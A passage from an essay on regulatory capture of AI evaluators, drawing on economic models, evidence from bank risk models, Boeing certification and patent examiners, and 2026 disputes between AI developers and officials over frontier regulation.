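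The bank tries to persuade the regulator with an argument, which the model represents as a ball drawn from an urn. Green balls are arguments against stricter regulation and red balls are arguments for it. A good bank's urn is 80% green (pG = 0.8) and a bad bank's is 20% green (pB = 0.2). The bank pays for each draw, puts back the balls it doesn't like, and shows the regulator a single ball that it does like. The regulator never learns how many draws the bank made.

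Arguments also differ in complexity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank can follow arguments up to its own sophistication, *S* = 0.7. The regulator makes persuasion harder by rejecting arguments below a minimum complexity, which settles at 0.432. A usable argument must be green and have a complexity between 0.432 and 0.7. A good bank finds one on 21.4% of its draws (0.8 × 0.268), and a bad bank on 5.4%.

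Escaping strict regulation is worth 20 to either bank. A good bank will search if a draw costs less than 20 × 0.214 = 4.29, and a bad bank if it costs less than 1.07. The cost of a draw varies from bank to bank, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the shares that search until they succeed are

good: 1 − *e*^(−4.29) ≈ 99%

bad: 1 − *e*^(−1.07) ≈ 66%

Two-thirds of the bad banks thus escape regulation with a true argument that the regulator fully understands. Of the banks that present such an argument, 60% are good, which is just enough for the regulator to give way. If each bank had to show the first ball it drew, a green one would make the regulator 80% sure that the bank was good. Although no bank lies, letting banks choose which evidence to show cuts the regulator's gain in confidence by two-thirds, from 30 percentage points above the initial 50% to 10.

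The results get worse when some regulators understand less than the banks. Hakenes and Schnabel suppose that half can follow arguments only up to a complexity of 0.5. If these regulators admitted their limits, they would accept only simpler arguments, lower the minimum to 0.232, and decide as well as their cleverer colleagues. But a regulator's future salary depends on looking clever, so the weaker ones accept arguments they can't follow. Banks respond by presenting complex arguments that count against them, hoping to meet a regulator who won't notice.

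The formulas then imply that a regulator who hides his ignorance lets through nearly all the good banks and about 95% of the bad ones. Only 51% of the banks he lets through are good, so he has learned almost nothing from his review and would do better to regulate every bank strictly. The sophisticated regulator still stops about a third of the bad banks.

A crisis does little to expose an unsophisticated regulator, because sophisticated ones also let through many bad banks. An observer who sees a crisis lowers their estimate of the chance that the responsible regulator was sophisticated only from 50% to about 43%, whereas a regulator's admission of ignorance lowers it to zero at once. Some evidence suggests that worries about reputation affect real officials. Agrell and Gautier cite a 2002 study of American state utility commissions by the economist Clare Leaver, which found that less able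 regulators set more generous price caps when their terms were shorter. Leaver attributes this to fear of complaints from the firms.

Hakenes and Schnabel assume that the regulator can consider only one argument and can't commit to ignoring the bank, which makes it look especially helpless. An evaluator that could ask for every test a developer ran, including those with bad results, would see something closer to the full evidence. Hakenes and Schnabel's suggestions include better pay for supervisors and a simple minimum standard as a backstop, such as a fixed ratio of capital to total assets, which supervisors can apply without a clever argument.

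### Banks' internal risk models

Banking offers the best data on what happens when firms measure their own risk. Under the first international Basel agreement, a bank needed a fixed amount of capital for every corporate loan. The second agreement, Basel II, let large banks estimate each borrower's probability of default with their own models and hold less capital against loans that appeared safe. Supervisors had to approve the models, and many banks had more than 100, with thousands of parameters in all.

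*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) uses the German central bank's records of individual loans to study the introduction of Basel II in Germany in 2007. Banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. A company could therefore have loans from two banks, one that used its own estimate to set its capital and another that was still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the first could hold less capital by reporting a low number.

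The first kind of bank did report lower estimates for the same company in the same year. Overall, the estimates banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. For example, loans with a reported default risk of 1% would actually have defaulted at a rate of 1.5% to 2%. The gap appeared in every year up to 2012, through a downturn and a recovery, so bad luck in one recession can't explain it.

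The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the lenders knew about the risk and left it out of the numbers they gave the supervisor. Market power could also explain the higher rates, so the researchers looked for a pattern it would not produce. Under the capital rules, a small reduction in reported risk lowers a bank's capital requirement much more if the loan already looks safe, and underreporting was largest for these loans. It was also worse under the advanced version of the system, which let banks estimate their likely losses as well as the chance of default. In the *Journal of Finance* version, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) add that banks with more to gain underreported more.

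Banks first moved the loans they had the most data on, rather than their most unusual portfolios. This should have made the approved models more accurate than the others, so the true effect may be larger than the measured one.

American evidence is similar. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the risks reported by banks that had lent to the same borrower through the same syndicate. Banks short of capital reported lower risks than their partners did. Across a portfolio, the difference in the estimated probability of default could reach one percentage point, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third.

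Neither study observed the supervisors at work, so we can't tell whether they were saving effort, hiding confusion or doing their best with an impossible job. The German supervisors withheld approval until they felt comfortable with a model, but they still approved biased ones. The bias also gave the large banks a commercial advantage, as those that adopted the new system increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not.

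Economists could discover all this because companies default every year and a public register records the defaults. AI evaluators have no such record for the dangers that matter most. If a developer estimates that its model has a 1% chance of helping to cause a catastrophe and the true figure is 2%, many years could pass before anyone could show that the estimate was wrong.

### Aircraft that the manufacturer helped to certify

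The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees on Boeing's payroll approve some of the company's design work on the agency's behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months, using company and agency records as well as interviews, and published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

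Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react to a false activation within four seconds, in line with federal guidance. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not report this finding to the FAA, and neither did the Boeing employees who represented the agency and knew of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

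This goes beyond soft capture, because Boeing withheld its most important result instead of substituting a weaker study. It is closer to the urn example, since the regulator saw the assumption that supported approval but not the test that undermined that assumption. The report covers this case because it ended in disaster, so the case can't show how often delegation fails, and American airliners had a very good safety record under the same system. But aviation has advantages that AI lacks. The FAA had decades of experience with airliners and could ground the aircraft, and investigators could trace a crash to its cause within months.

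### What developers give to governments

Governments now get much of their evidence about frontier models from the developers, who choose the tests and the thresholds. A developer usually releases a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. California's SB 53 makes part of this practice mandatory. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model, and must send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

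The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers that sign it to give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, with test results and a detailed justification for treating the remaining risk as acceptable. The justification resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI Office has the power to check the justification itself, but it starts from an argument the developer wrote.

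All of these documents carry the developer's name, so a government that reads them directly is in the situation shown in the last row of the table, where a weak signal does little harm because everyone knows its source. The danger begins when an evaluator repeats a developer's figures in its own report and ministers take them for independent findings. A public evaluator could largely avoid this by stating, for each result, who designed the test, who ran it and who scored it. Adding this label would take almost no effort, and in the running example it is worth 2.6 to the public, more than the evaluator's own signal.

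SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Agrell and Gautier assume that nobody can punish a firm for an inaccurate signal, so this ban should make developers' evidence somewhat better than their model predicts. The ban would help much less in the urn example, where an honest bank presents only true arguments. A developer could run ten versions of a test and accurately describe only the three that turned out well, without saying anything false. The European code partly deals with this by asking for random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which keeps the company from picking flattering answers, though it can still pick a flattering test.

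A developer's own tests sometimes lead to stricter treatment of its model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, because it could not rule out through its own testing that the model would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had no legal duty to reach this conclusion, and a company that cared only about escaping restrictions would have kept testing until it got a favourable result. Fear of causing a disaster probably makes AI developers more candid than banks were about the default risk of corporate loans. It is harder to say how much of that candour would survive a rule that delayed a release by six months, since the German banks underreported risk most where they had most to gain.

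Capture by sophistication seems most likely in safety cases. A developer might use methods that its own researchers invented the year before to argue that patterns in a model's internal computations show it is safe. An evaluator who can't follow the argument has to admit this to colleagues who may also be pretending to understand it. Officials' ability to check such a claim themselves depends partly on their access and tools.

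### When openness to influence brings better evidence

Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, argues that it can be a mistake for a regulator to keep industry at a distance, as AI evaluators might do with developers. In his model, capture means that the industry has shifted the regulator's own preferences through costly effort. Some efforts, such as entertaining officials, only win sympathy. Others, such as paying for research, also reduce uncertainty about which policy is best. An industry that hopes to win the regulator over has more reason to pay for research, so a regulator whom nobody can influence may end up knowing less.

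Tai concludes that a regulator who starts out more opposed to the industry than the government is, and who yields only to influence that conveys information, can serve the government better than one who shares its views and never changes them. He illustrates the argument by comparing two sets of rules made by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Two cases can show that the logic is plausible, but not how often it applies.

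In the example from the first section, the threshold was 10 percentage points and developers asked for 20. Suppose the government wants to keep it at 10, but the evaluator's director would choose 6. Developers pay for a careful study of how exercises compare with real break-ins, and over many meetings about it they also make the director 4 points more lenient. The threshold ends at 10, apart from any change that the study justifies, and the government has a study it would otherwise not have had. If the director had started at 10, the same meetings would have moved the threshold to 14.

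The argument fails if developers can win the director over with dinners and flattery, because research then costs them more and gains them nothing extra. It also fails if the government misjudges how far the director will move, or if the research is uninformative. Studies chosen from the urn would win the director over without teaching anyone much, so Tai's result depends on someone being able to tell a good study from a poor one.

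In Agrell and Gautier's model of soft capture, the firm also supplies information under pressure, but the public loses. The main difference is that the firm's study replaces a better one that the regulator could have produced alone, whereas in Tai's model it adds to what the regulator knows. A related paper by Tai, *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, goes further and describes agencies whose policy views lead an outside group to produce better information than a political leader could have obtained from the group directly.

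Which model fits an AI evaluator therefore depends on the evidence it needs. Only the developer can say how it trained a model, which safeguards failed during internal use or what an extra month of testing would cost. An evaluator that seems open to persuasion may learn more about these things than one that treats every meeting as a risk. But an evaluator with adequate access can measure for itself whether a model helps novices break into a network. If it accepts the developer's result instead, it gives up better evidence.

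## Careers, staff and shared outlook

An evaluator whose own tests find something damaging still has to report it, and the developer may be able to make staying silent more attractive. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies this problem in organisations with three levels. A worker produces something, a supervisor checks it, and a principal pays them according to the supervisor's report. If the principal can see every payment, a fixed salary keeps the supervisor honest, because a false report earns nothing extra. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the two can agree on a false report and share the proceeds. Tirole cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told managers little.

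### What a report has to be worth

Laffont and Tirole applied the idea to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, an agency sometimes finds proof that a firm's costs are low, and the legislature depends on the agency to pass it on. The agency can hide proof but can't forge it.

Let *A* be what the firm loses if the proof comes out. A favour worth $1 to an official costs the firm 1 + λ dollars. The extra λ covers the risk of prosecution, the fact that officials would rather have cash than hospitality, and their discomfort at betraying the public. The firm can therefore offer a favour worth at most *A*/(1 + λ), and the government prevents collusion if

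*b* ≥ *A*/(1 + λ)

where *b* is what the official gains by reporting the proof instead of hiding it.

In the earlier example, a developer was equally likely to have low or high costs for each round of safety work. Suppose that when costs are low, an evaluator finds proof half the time. With proof, the government pays the developer only its costs. Without proof, low costs become less likely, and the government asks for 15 rounds in the high-cost contract, which leaves a low-cost developer a rent of 30. The developer would lose this rent if the evaluator revealed the proof. If λ is 1, the developer can offer the evaluator a favour worth up to 15, and the government has to offer a bonus of 15 to match it.

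The government can save a little by cutting the high-cost contract to 14.5 rounds, because a smaller rent also lowers the price of silence.

| Evaluator | Rounds in the high-cost contract | Bonus for proof | Average public surplus, before salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | – | 130 |
| Always honest | 15 | 0 | 137.25 |
| Open to favours, with a bonus | 14.5 | 14.5 | 133.56 |
| Open to favours, without a bonus | 14 | 0 | 130 |

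The possibility of collusion leaves the public 3.69 worse off even though no favours are exchanged. Laffont and Tirole therefore expect most of the effects of capture to appear in the precautions governments take against it. One precaution is to reduce what the industry has at stake, which here lowers the baseline for measuring drift from 15 rounds to 14.5.

Few civil servants can earn a bonus for reporting bad news about a company, though a promotion could serve the same purpose. Conscience also helps, because if betraying the public bothered the evaluator so much that λ was 9, the largest favour would be worth only 3. But the favour need not be money. Laffont and Tirole list later jobs, personal relationships, help from friendly politicians and an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public.

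### Why a job can work better than a bribe

An official cannot go to court to enforce a firm's promise of a favour in return for keeping quiet about evidence against it. Once the official has kept quiet, a firm that cares only about money would do best to give nothing, and an official who expects this will report the evidence. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains how a firm that deals with a long series of officials can overcome this problem by hiring them.

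In each period, an official checks whether a product is safe, reports, and then leaves the agency. The firm earns *G* if the government authorises the product. The product is unsafe with probability *q*. If the official discovers that it is unsafe, there is a probability η that the evidence can't be hidden. Otherwise, the official can hide it at a personal cost *c*. The firm values a dollar next period at δ dollars today, so a patient firm has δ close to 1.

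De Chiara and Schwarz draw their charts with *q* = 0.5, η = 0.8, *G* = 20 and *c* = 0.5. Hidden evidence then wins the firm an extra authorisation in 10% of periods, which is worth 2 per period on average. In return, the firm pays a salary premium *P* to every official whose report was clean, or 60% of them, including those who honestly found nothing. If it ever withholds the premium, later officials will notice and stop hiding evidence. The firm therefore keeps its promise as long as the premium is no larger than the future profit it protects:

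*P* ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (2 − 0.6*P*)

With δ = 0.9, the largest credible premium is about 2.81. Hiding evidence lowers the official's payoff by 0.5, so the government needs a bonus of about 2.31 to prevent it. If δ is below about 0.23, no credible premium makes up for that loss, and the government can let officials move to industry jobs without worrying about capture.

A job can build this reputation because it is public, whereas the next official wouldn't know about a secret bribe. The firm can also plausibly say that it wanted the person's skills. Officials can see what happened to their predecessors, so nobody needs to discuss a deal. Protecting whistleblowers would do little good because there is no conversation to reveal.

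Frontier AI has some of the conditions for this kind of capture. A few developers deal with the same public evaluators each time they train a new model, and a researcher's change of employer is hard to hide in a small field. But *G* may be fairly small for UK AISI and the American evaluator, because neither can block a release. A bad report could still embarrass a developer or prompt another agency to act. The EU AI Office can have a model withdrawn, so its officials' silence would be worth more to developers. Giving the British and American bodies similar powers would make their reports more useful, but would also give developers a stronger reason to influence the people who write them.

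### Employers that want skill

The prospect of a job in industry could also make officials work harder. De Chiara and Schwarz cite a 1995 model by the economist Yeon-Koo Che in which this prospect encourages officials to acquire expertise. A law firm that defends companies against a regulator wants people who know how strong cases are built, and an official can show that knowledge by winning cases. Similarly, an AI developer's safety team would presumably rather hire an evaluator who found a flaw that everyone else had missed than one who approved everything, though the developer's lobbyists might prefer the more lenient evaluator.

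Even if employers reward only ability, regulation can suffer because the ablest people leave. Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, assume that regulators get some satisfaction from public service, or learn something useful, in addition to their pay. In the model, these benefits make it harder, rather than easier, for agencies to recruit good staff.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A bank earns 100 from each successful project. Able workers succeed 80% of the time and less able workers 50%, so competition between banks drives their average pay up to 80 and 50. Both kinds of worker would get satisfaction worth 20 from regulating. An agency that pays for success can attract the less able workers with 60 per success (50% of 60, plus 20, equals 50), but it has to pay 75 to attract the able ones (80% of 75, plus 20, equals 80). Because the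 satisfaction is worth the same to everyone, it replaces a larger share of the less able workers' pay, and each of their successes costs the agency less.

In Bond and Glode's model, regulatory agencies lose their most able workers to banks during a financial boom. Fewer and less capable regulators then supervise more bankers, and misconduct rises. Government AI agencies could lose evaluators in the same way if developers raise salaries faster than governments can match. Standards might then loosen because the remaining staff couldn't answer a developer's technical objection, or because they were afraid to admit that they couldn't.

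The prediction depends on able people getting no more satisfaction from public work than others do. That assumption may be wrong for AI safety, which attracts some very able researchers who think AI could be disastrous. Transformer reports a widespread view that CAISI, despite its small size, had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

### Patent examiners and securities lawyers

The best evidence of officials favouring future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

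Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The patent office assigns applications within each technical group more or less at random, so the examiners could not have chosen easy cases from these firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared each examiner's decisions across firms, so a tendency for generous examiners to leave does not explain the result.

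A firm might still have hired examiners because they had been generous to it for some unrelated reason, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other firms the examiners might have hoped to join. Examiners who later went into private practice granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. They also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The favouritism was weaker during recessions, when firms were hiring fewer people.

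Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. Together these results are strong evidence that the hope of a job led examiners to lower their standards. As Tabakovic and Wollmann stress, the results do not show that anyone made a deal, because an unspoken understanding would produce the same data. Busy supervisors approve most of an examiner's decisions as a formality, so a team that checked its members' results would be harder to influence than an examiner.

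A 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), by deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, found something close to the opposite. The SEC has a busy revolving door. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 789 notices in five years from former staff who intended to represent clients before the agency, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The study examined cases against companies accused of misstating their accounts and measured each lawyer's aggressiveness by, for example, the damages collected and whether the lawyer sought criminal proceedings. According to De Chiara and Schwarz's summary, more aggressive lawyers were slightly more likely to join law firms later, especially firms that specialised in SEC cases, while lawyers who took jobs in Washington tended to be more lenient.

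Both findings could be true of the same people. The SEC study compares lawyers' general toughness but, as Tabakovic and Wollmann point out, does not examine how they treated particular defendants. An official could be strict with most companies to build a reputation and go easy on the one they hoped to join. Credit-rating analysts seem to do something like this. Elisabeth Kempf, whose work Tabakovic and Wollmann cite, found that analysts who later moved to firms they had rated were more accurate overall but gave those firms slightly better ratings. An AI agency that judged its staff only by their average strictness could miss such favouritism.

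### Deference without favours

Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook without expecting anything from it. James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, calls this cultural capture. He told ProMarket, a website about economics and regulation, that he began to think about it because many financial regulators before the 2008 crisis seemed to believe sincerely in deregulation. Kwak thinks officials are more likely to accept an argument from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially.

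At the time, regulators and Wall Street lobbyists had often attended the same schools, and the bankers had the more prestigious jobs. Kwak thinks the problem is most likely where people regard an industry as the future and its work is highly technical. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. One-sided contact makes the problem worse. Kwak recalls Gary Gensler, then head of the US commodity futures regulator, saying that 95% of his meetings were with banks and industry associations. An office whose job is to be the AI industry's main point of contact could easily have a similar mix of meetings.

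Some of the most direct evidence of such deference comes from a review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim of Columbia University to examine how it had supervised banks before the crisis. In his internal report, which the news organisation ProPublica later made public, Beim wrote that a number of people thought supervisors had shown the banks "excessive deference" and had therefore been less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up.

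In 2014 ProPublica released recordings that Carmen Segarra had secretly made as an examiner at the New York Fed. In one, her supervisor tries to persuade her to drop her finding that Goldman Sachs had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her, and she sued, alleging that the finding was the reason.

The review and the recordings make deference plausible but can't show how much it changed supervision. People who spoke to Beim after the crisis had an obvious failure to explain, and Segarra recorded only one workplace. Supervisors may also have agreed with banks because the banks' arguments were good. Kwak himself concedes that it is impossible to tell whether cultural capture influenced an individual decision.

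An agency could run a controlled experiment to check whether a developer's status sways its evaluators. It might give them all the same argument for loosening a test, attributed to a leading developer in half of the copies and to an unknown academic in the others. If evaluators accepted the argument more often when it was attributed to the developer, the cause would be status and not the argument's quality, though some deference to a developer might be reasonable on matters only it can know.

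Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent and action by the industry, while Kwak describes cultural capture more as an outcome than as a strategy. If evaluators adopt developers' views simply because both groups attended the same universities and socialize together, the change in a standard is drift but probably not capture. It becomes capture if developers cultivate friendships with evaluators in order to change the standard. The public may be equally badly off either way, but only deliberate influence leaves evidence for investigators to find.

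### From the laboratories to the evaluators

Much of the expertise needed to test frontier models comes from the companies that build them. In 2026 CAISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led model alignment work at OpenAI, according to Transformer. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April, but the White House removed him after four days. The British institute has also recruited from the security services. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency.

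People who arrive from industry pose a different problem from people who hope to join it. De Chiara and Schwarz cite a 2017 study by Barbosa and Straub of officials who bought supplies for Brazil's public health system. Officials who later joined private suppliers had paid lower prices. After hiring officials from a supplier, the health system bought more from that company, at higher prices. If AI evaluators behaved similarly, those who came from a laboratory would be a greater concern than those about to leave for one.

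The comparison may be unfair to AI researchers. Someone who leaves a developer to test its models for the government may have left because they distrusted the company, and they would know where to look for problems. An evaluator that employs many former developer researchers might share the developers' ideas about which dangers matter and still test strictly for those dangers. The developers' influence would then be visible in what the evaluator neglected to test.

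In Bond and Glode's model, the gap between public and private salaries determines which officials stay in government. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, that gap alone does not lead an official to hide evidence. The official does so only if a friendly report brings a better job offer than a strict one. An evaluator whom several developers would hire after either report therefore has little reason to please any of them. The risk is greater if developers agree about who is difficult, because an evaluator who writes a strict report on one company could then lose offers from all of them. The patent examiners were generous even to firms that had not hired them, which suggests that officials do think about the wider job market.

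Conflict-of-interest rules must account for these differences. A rule that keeps researchers away from a former employer's models guards against bias from loyalty and old friendships, but it wastes their knowledge of the models they understand best. It also doesn't stop them from favoring a company they hope to join. Restrictions on later employment reduce that risk, but they may discourage good candidates from joining the agency, as Tabakovic and Wollmann warn about patent examiners.

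None of these studies covers AI testing, so they don't show how far a former employer or a hoped-for job changes the result of an AI evaluation. To find out, a researcher would need to know who worked on each evaluation, where they had worked before and where they went next. The evaluator would also have to assign staff to models more or less at random, and the researcher would need a later measure of whether its judgement was right, as citations provide for patents. Outsiders can't do this for the American evaluator while it publishes no reports on particular models, but it could keep the records itself and let an independent auditor analyse them.

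## Who writes the standards and what developers want from them

An evaluator's staff usually apply a standard that other people wrote. Developers can influence that standard when officials choose which dangers to regulate, during drafting and public comment, when technical committees fill in the details, and at every revision.

### From an agenda to a final text

Choosing which dangers the standards should cover comes first and may matter most. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews about American AI policy, conducted in early 2024 with people from government, research and civil society. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of them, more than any other kind of influence. Interviewees described companies that held workshops for officials on which harms were important, or that directed attention to the businesses using a model and away from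 the company that built it. One researcher thought the focus on generated text and images had left police and military uses of AI largely ignored. Test scores can't reveal this kind of influence, because nobody writes tests for dangers left off the agenda.

Whoever supplies the first draft also has an advantage, since everyone else must argue for each change. The Swedish electricity distributors got much of their own scheme into the regulator's 2005 proposal this way. AI companies similarly published safety policies before any law required them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, for example, set out which model abilities would lead the company to add safeguards. Some interviewees feared that such policies in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues reply that self-regulation can be beneficial, and a government with no experience of frontier models might reasonably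 start from the only worked example available.

Before an American agency issues a binding rule, it must publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone and consider them. Former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said in a survey that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which favours companies that have both. But the political scientist Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

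Laws often leave test methods to technical committees, which may work for years. Large companies can afford to send engineers to every meeting, unlike most civil-society groups. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected some companies of deliberately delaying the committees that write AI standards. A developer that dislikes a coming rule may benefit nearly as much from a year's delay as from a weaker text.

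### Looser rules, later rules and rules that rivals can't afford

Most developers would presumably like rules that cost them less or arrive later. A developer with a strong position may also like an expensive rule, provided that a rival can't bear the expense. Suppose a rule costs every company *c* a year. A rival earns a profit of π and leaves the market if *c* is larger than that. The leading company would earn an extra *g* if the rival left. It gains from the rule only if

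π < *c* < *g*

With π = 10 and *g* = 40, a rule that costs 15 drives out the rival and leaves the leader 25 better off, while a rule that costs 5 leaves the leader 5 worse off. The leader could therefore oppose a light rule and support a heavy one. But if the heavy rule exempts the rival, the leader loses the full 15. A company's attitude to exemptions is therefore better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation.

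The Chicago meatpackers are a popular historical parallel. According to *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a Malone News newsletter article hostile to the AI companies, the largest packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, the main dispute was over who would pay for it. The packers got the Treasury to pay, and their smaller competitors had to comply too. But Americans also got inspected meat, so the packers' commercial motive did not make the law worthless.

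Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said developers had no reason to protect a market before they had succeeded commercially, which is much less convincing now that Anthropic has prepared to sell shares to the public. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant to companies that spend a billion dollars training a model. That is still a good point about new frontier developers, since a $10 million audit would add 1% to that bill, but not about start-ups that adapt existing models cheaply. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to codify what they already do, which would cost them little more but force their competitors to catch up.

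A developer's requests can also change quickly. In March 2025 OpenAI answered a White House call for comments by proposing a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would spare companies the states' many AI bills. In the summer of 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters at the Capitol that he was open to compulsory testing before release, but that the "right version matters a lot", according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. That September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four California bills, according to Malone News. Any later measurement of a federal law's drift toward OpenAI's preferences will therefore depend on whether it uses the company's 2025 or 2026 requests.

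The design of a testing regime affects which developers can comply with it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes two proposals from the summer of 2026. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wanted a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. It would begin with voluntary reviews and might later decide who could enter the market. Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States that would certify companies and countries. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires, while start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder.

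### The dispute over pacing the frontier

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leading companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up and to give outside evaluators a permanent place in their offices. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as writing that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective method, because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. Within a day, Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

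David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, replied on 13 September in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were a duopoly and could slow down whenever they liked without permission. He accused them of seeking relief from antitrust law to form a cartel, an approval process that would override product liability, and evaluators to police competitors who were not even at the frontier. He also disputed the independence of METR, the evaluation group Amodei had named.

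Sacks had made a similar charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture regulators and blamed it for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack perplexing, according to The Decoder, which linked the quarrel to the company's support for California's SB 53. That law doesn't fit Sacks's argument very well, because its main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so most start-ups are exempt. The exemption makes Anthropic's support look more like sincere concern, or a wish to appear responsible, than an attempt to keep out small rivals.

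The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against a federal approval process. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb and a start-up can't. Liability depends on the damage a product does, so a large company would pay more if its models did more harm. Amodei asked for audits and, according to Townhall, did not mention liability. He also wrote that it would help "for antitrust reasons" if the government mediated the companies' discussions. When competitors agree on how fast to improve their products, customers usually lose, even with a government official in the room. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to letting makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generics.

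Amodei's best reply is that a company that slows down alone loses its place to one that doesn't. Suppose two developers each earn 6 a year while they race and 10 if both slow down, because they save on computing and have fewer accidents. If only one slows down, it earns 4 and the other earns 12. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they need something that binds them both. Economists use the same numbers to explain why firms form cartels. The two developers gain 4 each whether their agreement protects the public or exploits it, so we can't tell which it does from their profits. We would need to know how much the delay improves safety and how much the public loses through slower progress and higher prices.

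Sacks's advice that the two companies slow down on their own would work best if they had a long lead. But Townhall, arguing on his side, estimates that the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones and expects the gap to close. A six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead. Anthropic did delay the next stage of training its new model by at least six weeks, as Amodei announced in November, so he has accepted some disadvantage without waiting for a law. If the lead is that short, though, the companies could not slow down for long without losing it, which strengthens Amodei's case for a rule that covers everyone.

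Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed much more government power and set out principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the proposals include risk assessments before companies train or internally use advanced models, independent tests with government authority to block a model, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think this is too weak and want to ban superintelligent AI altogether, which Amodei rejects.

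The rules could be hardest on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Developers can't recall these models after release, and users can remove their safeguards. A government tester would therefore have to judge an open model by what it can do without safeguards, while a closed model could pass with them in place. Meta earned more than $60 billion last year, according to Townhall, and could easily pay for an audit, but some capable models might never pass as open releases. That could be a good reason not to release their weights, but the same test could also be a convenient way to remove a competitor.

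Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that wide access to AI protects people from a future in which a few companies and governments control it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Altman as trying to take both sides, because OpenAI sells closed models but supports investment in open ones. A law could restrict access to open-weight models without banning them, for example by requiring a demanding test before release.

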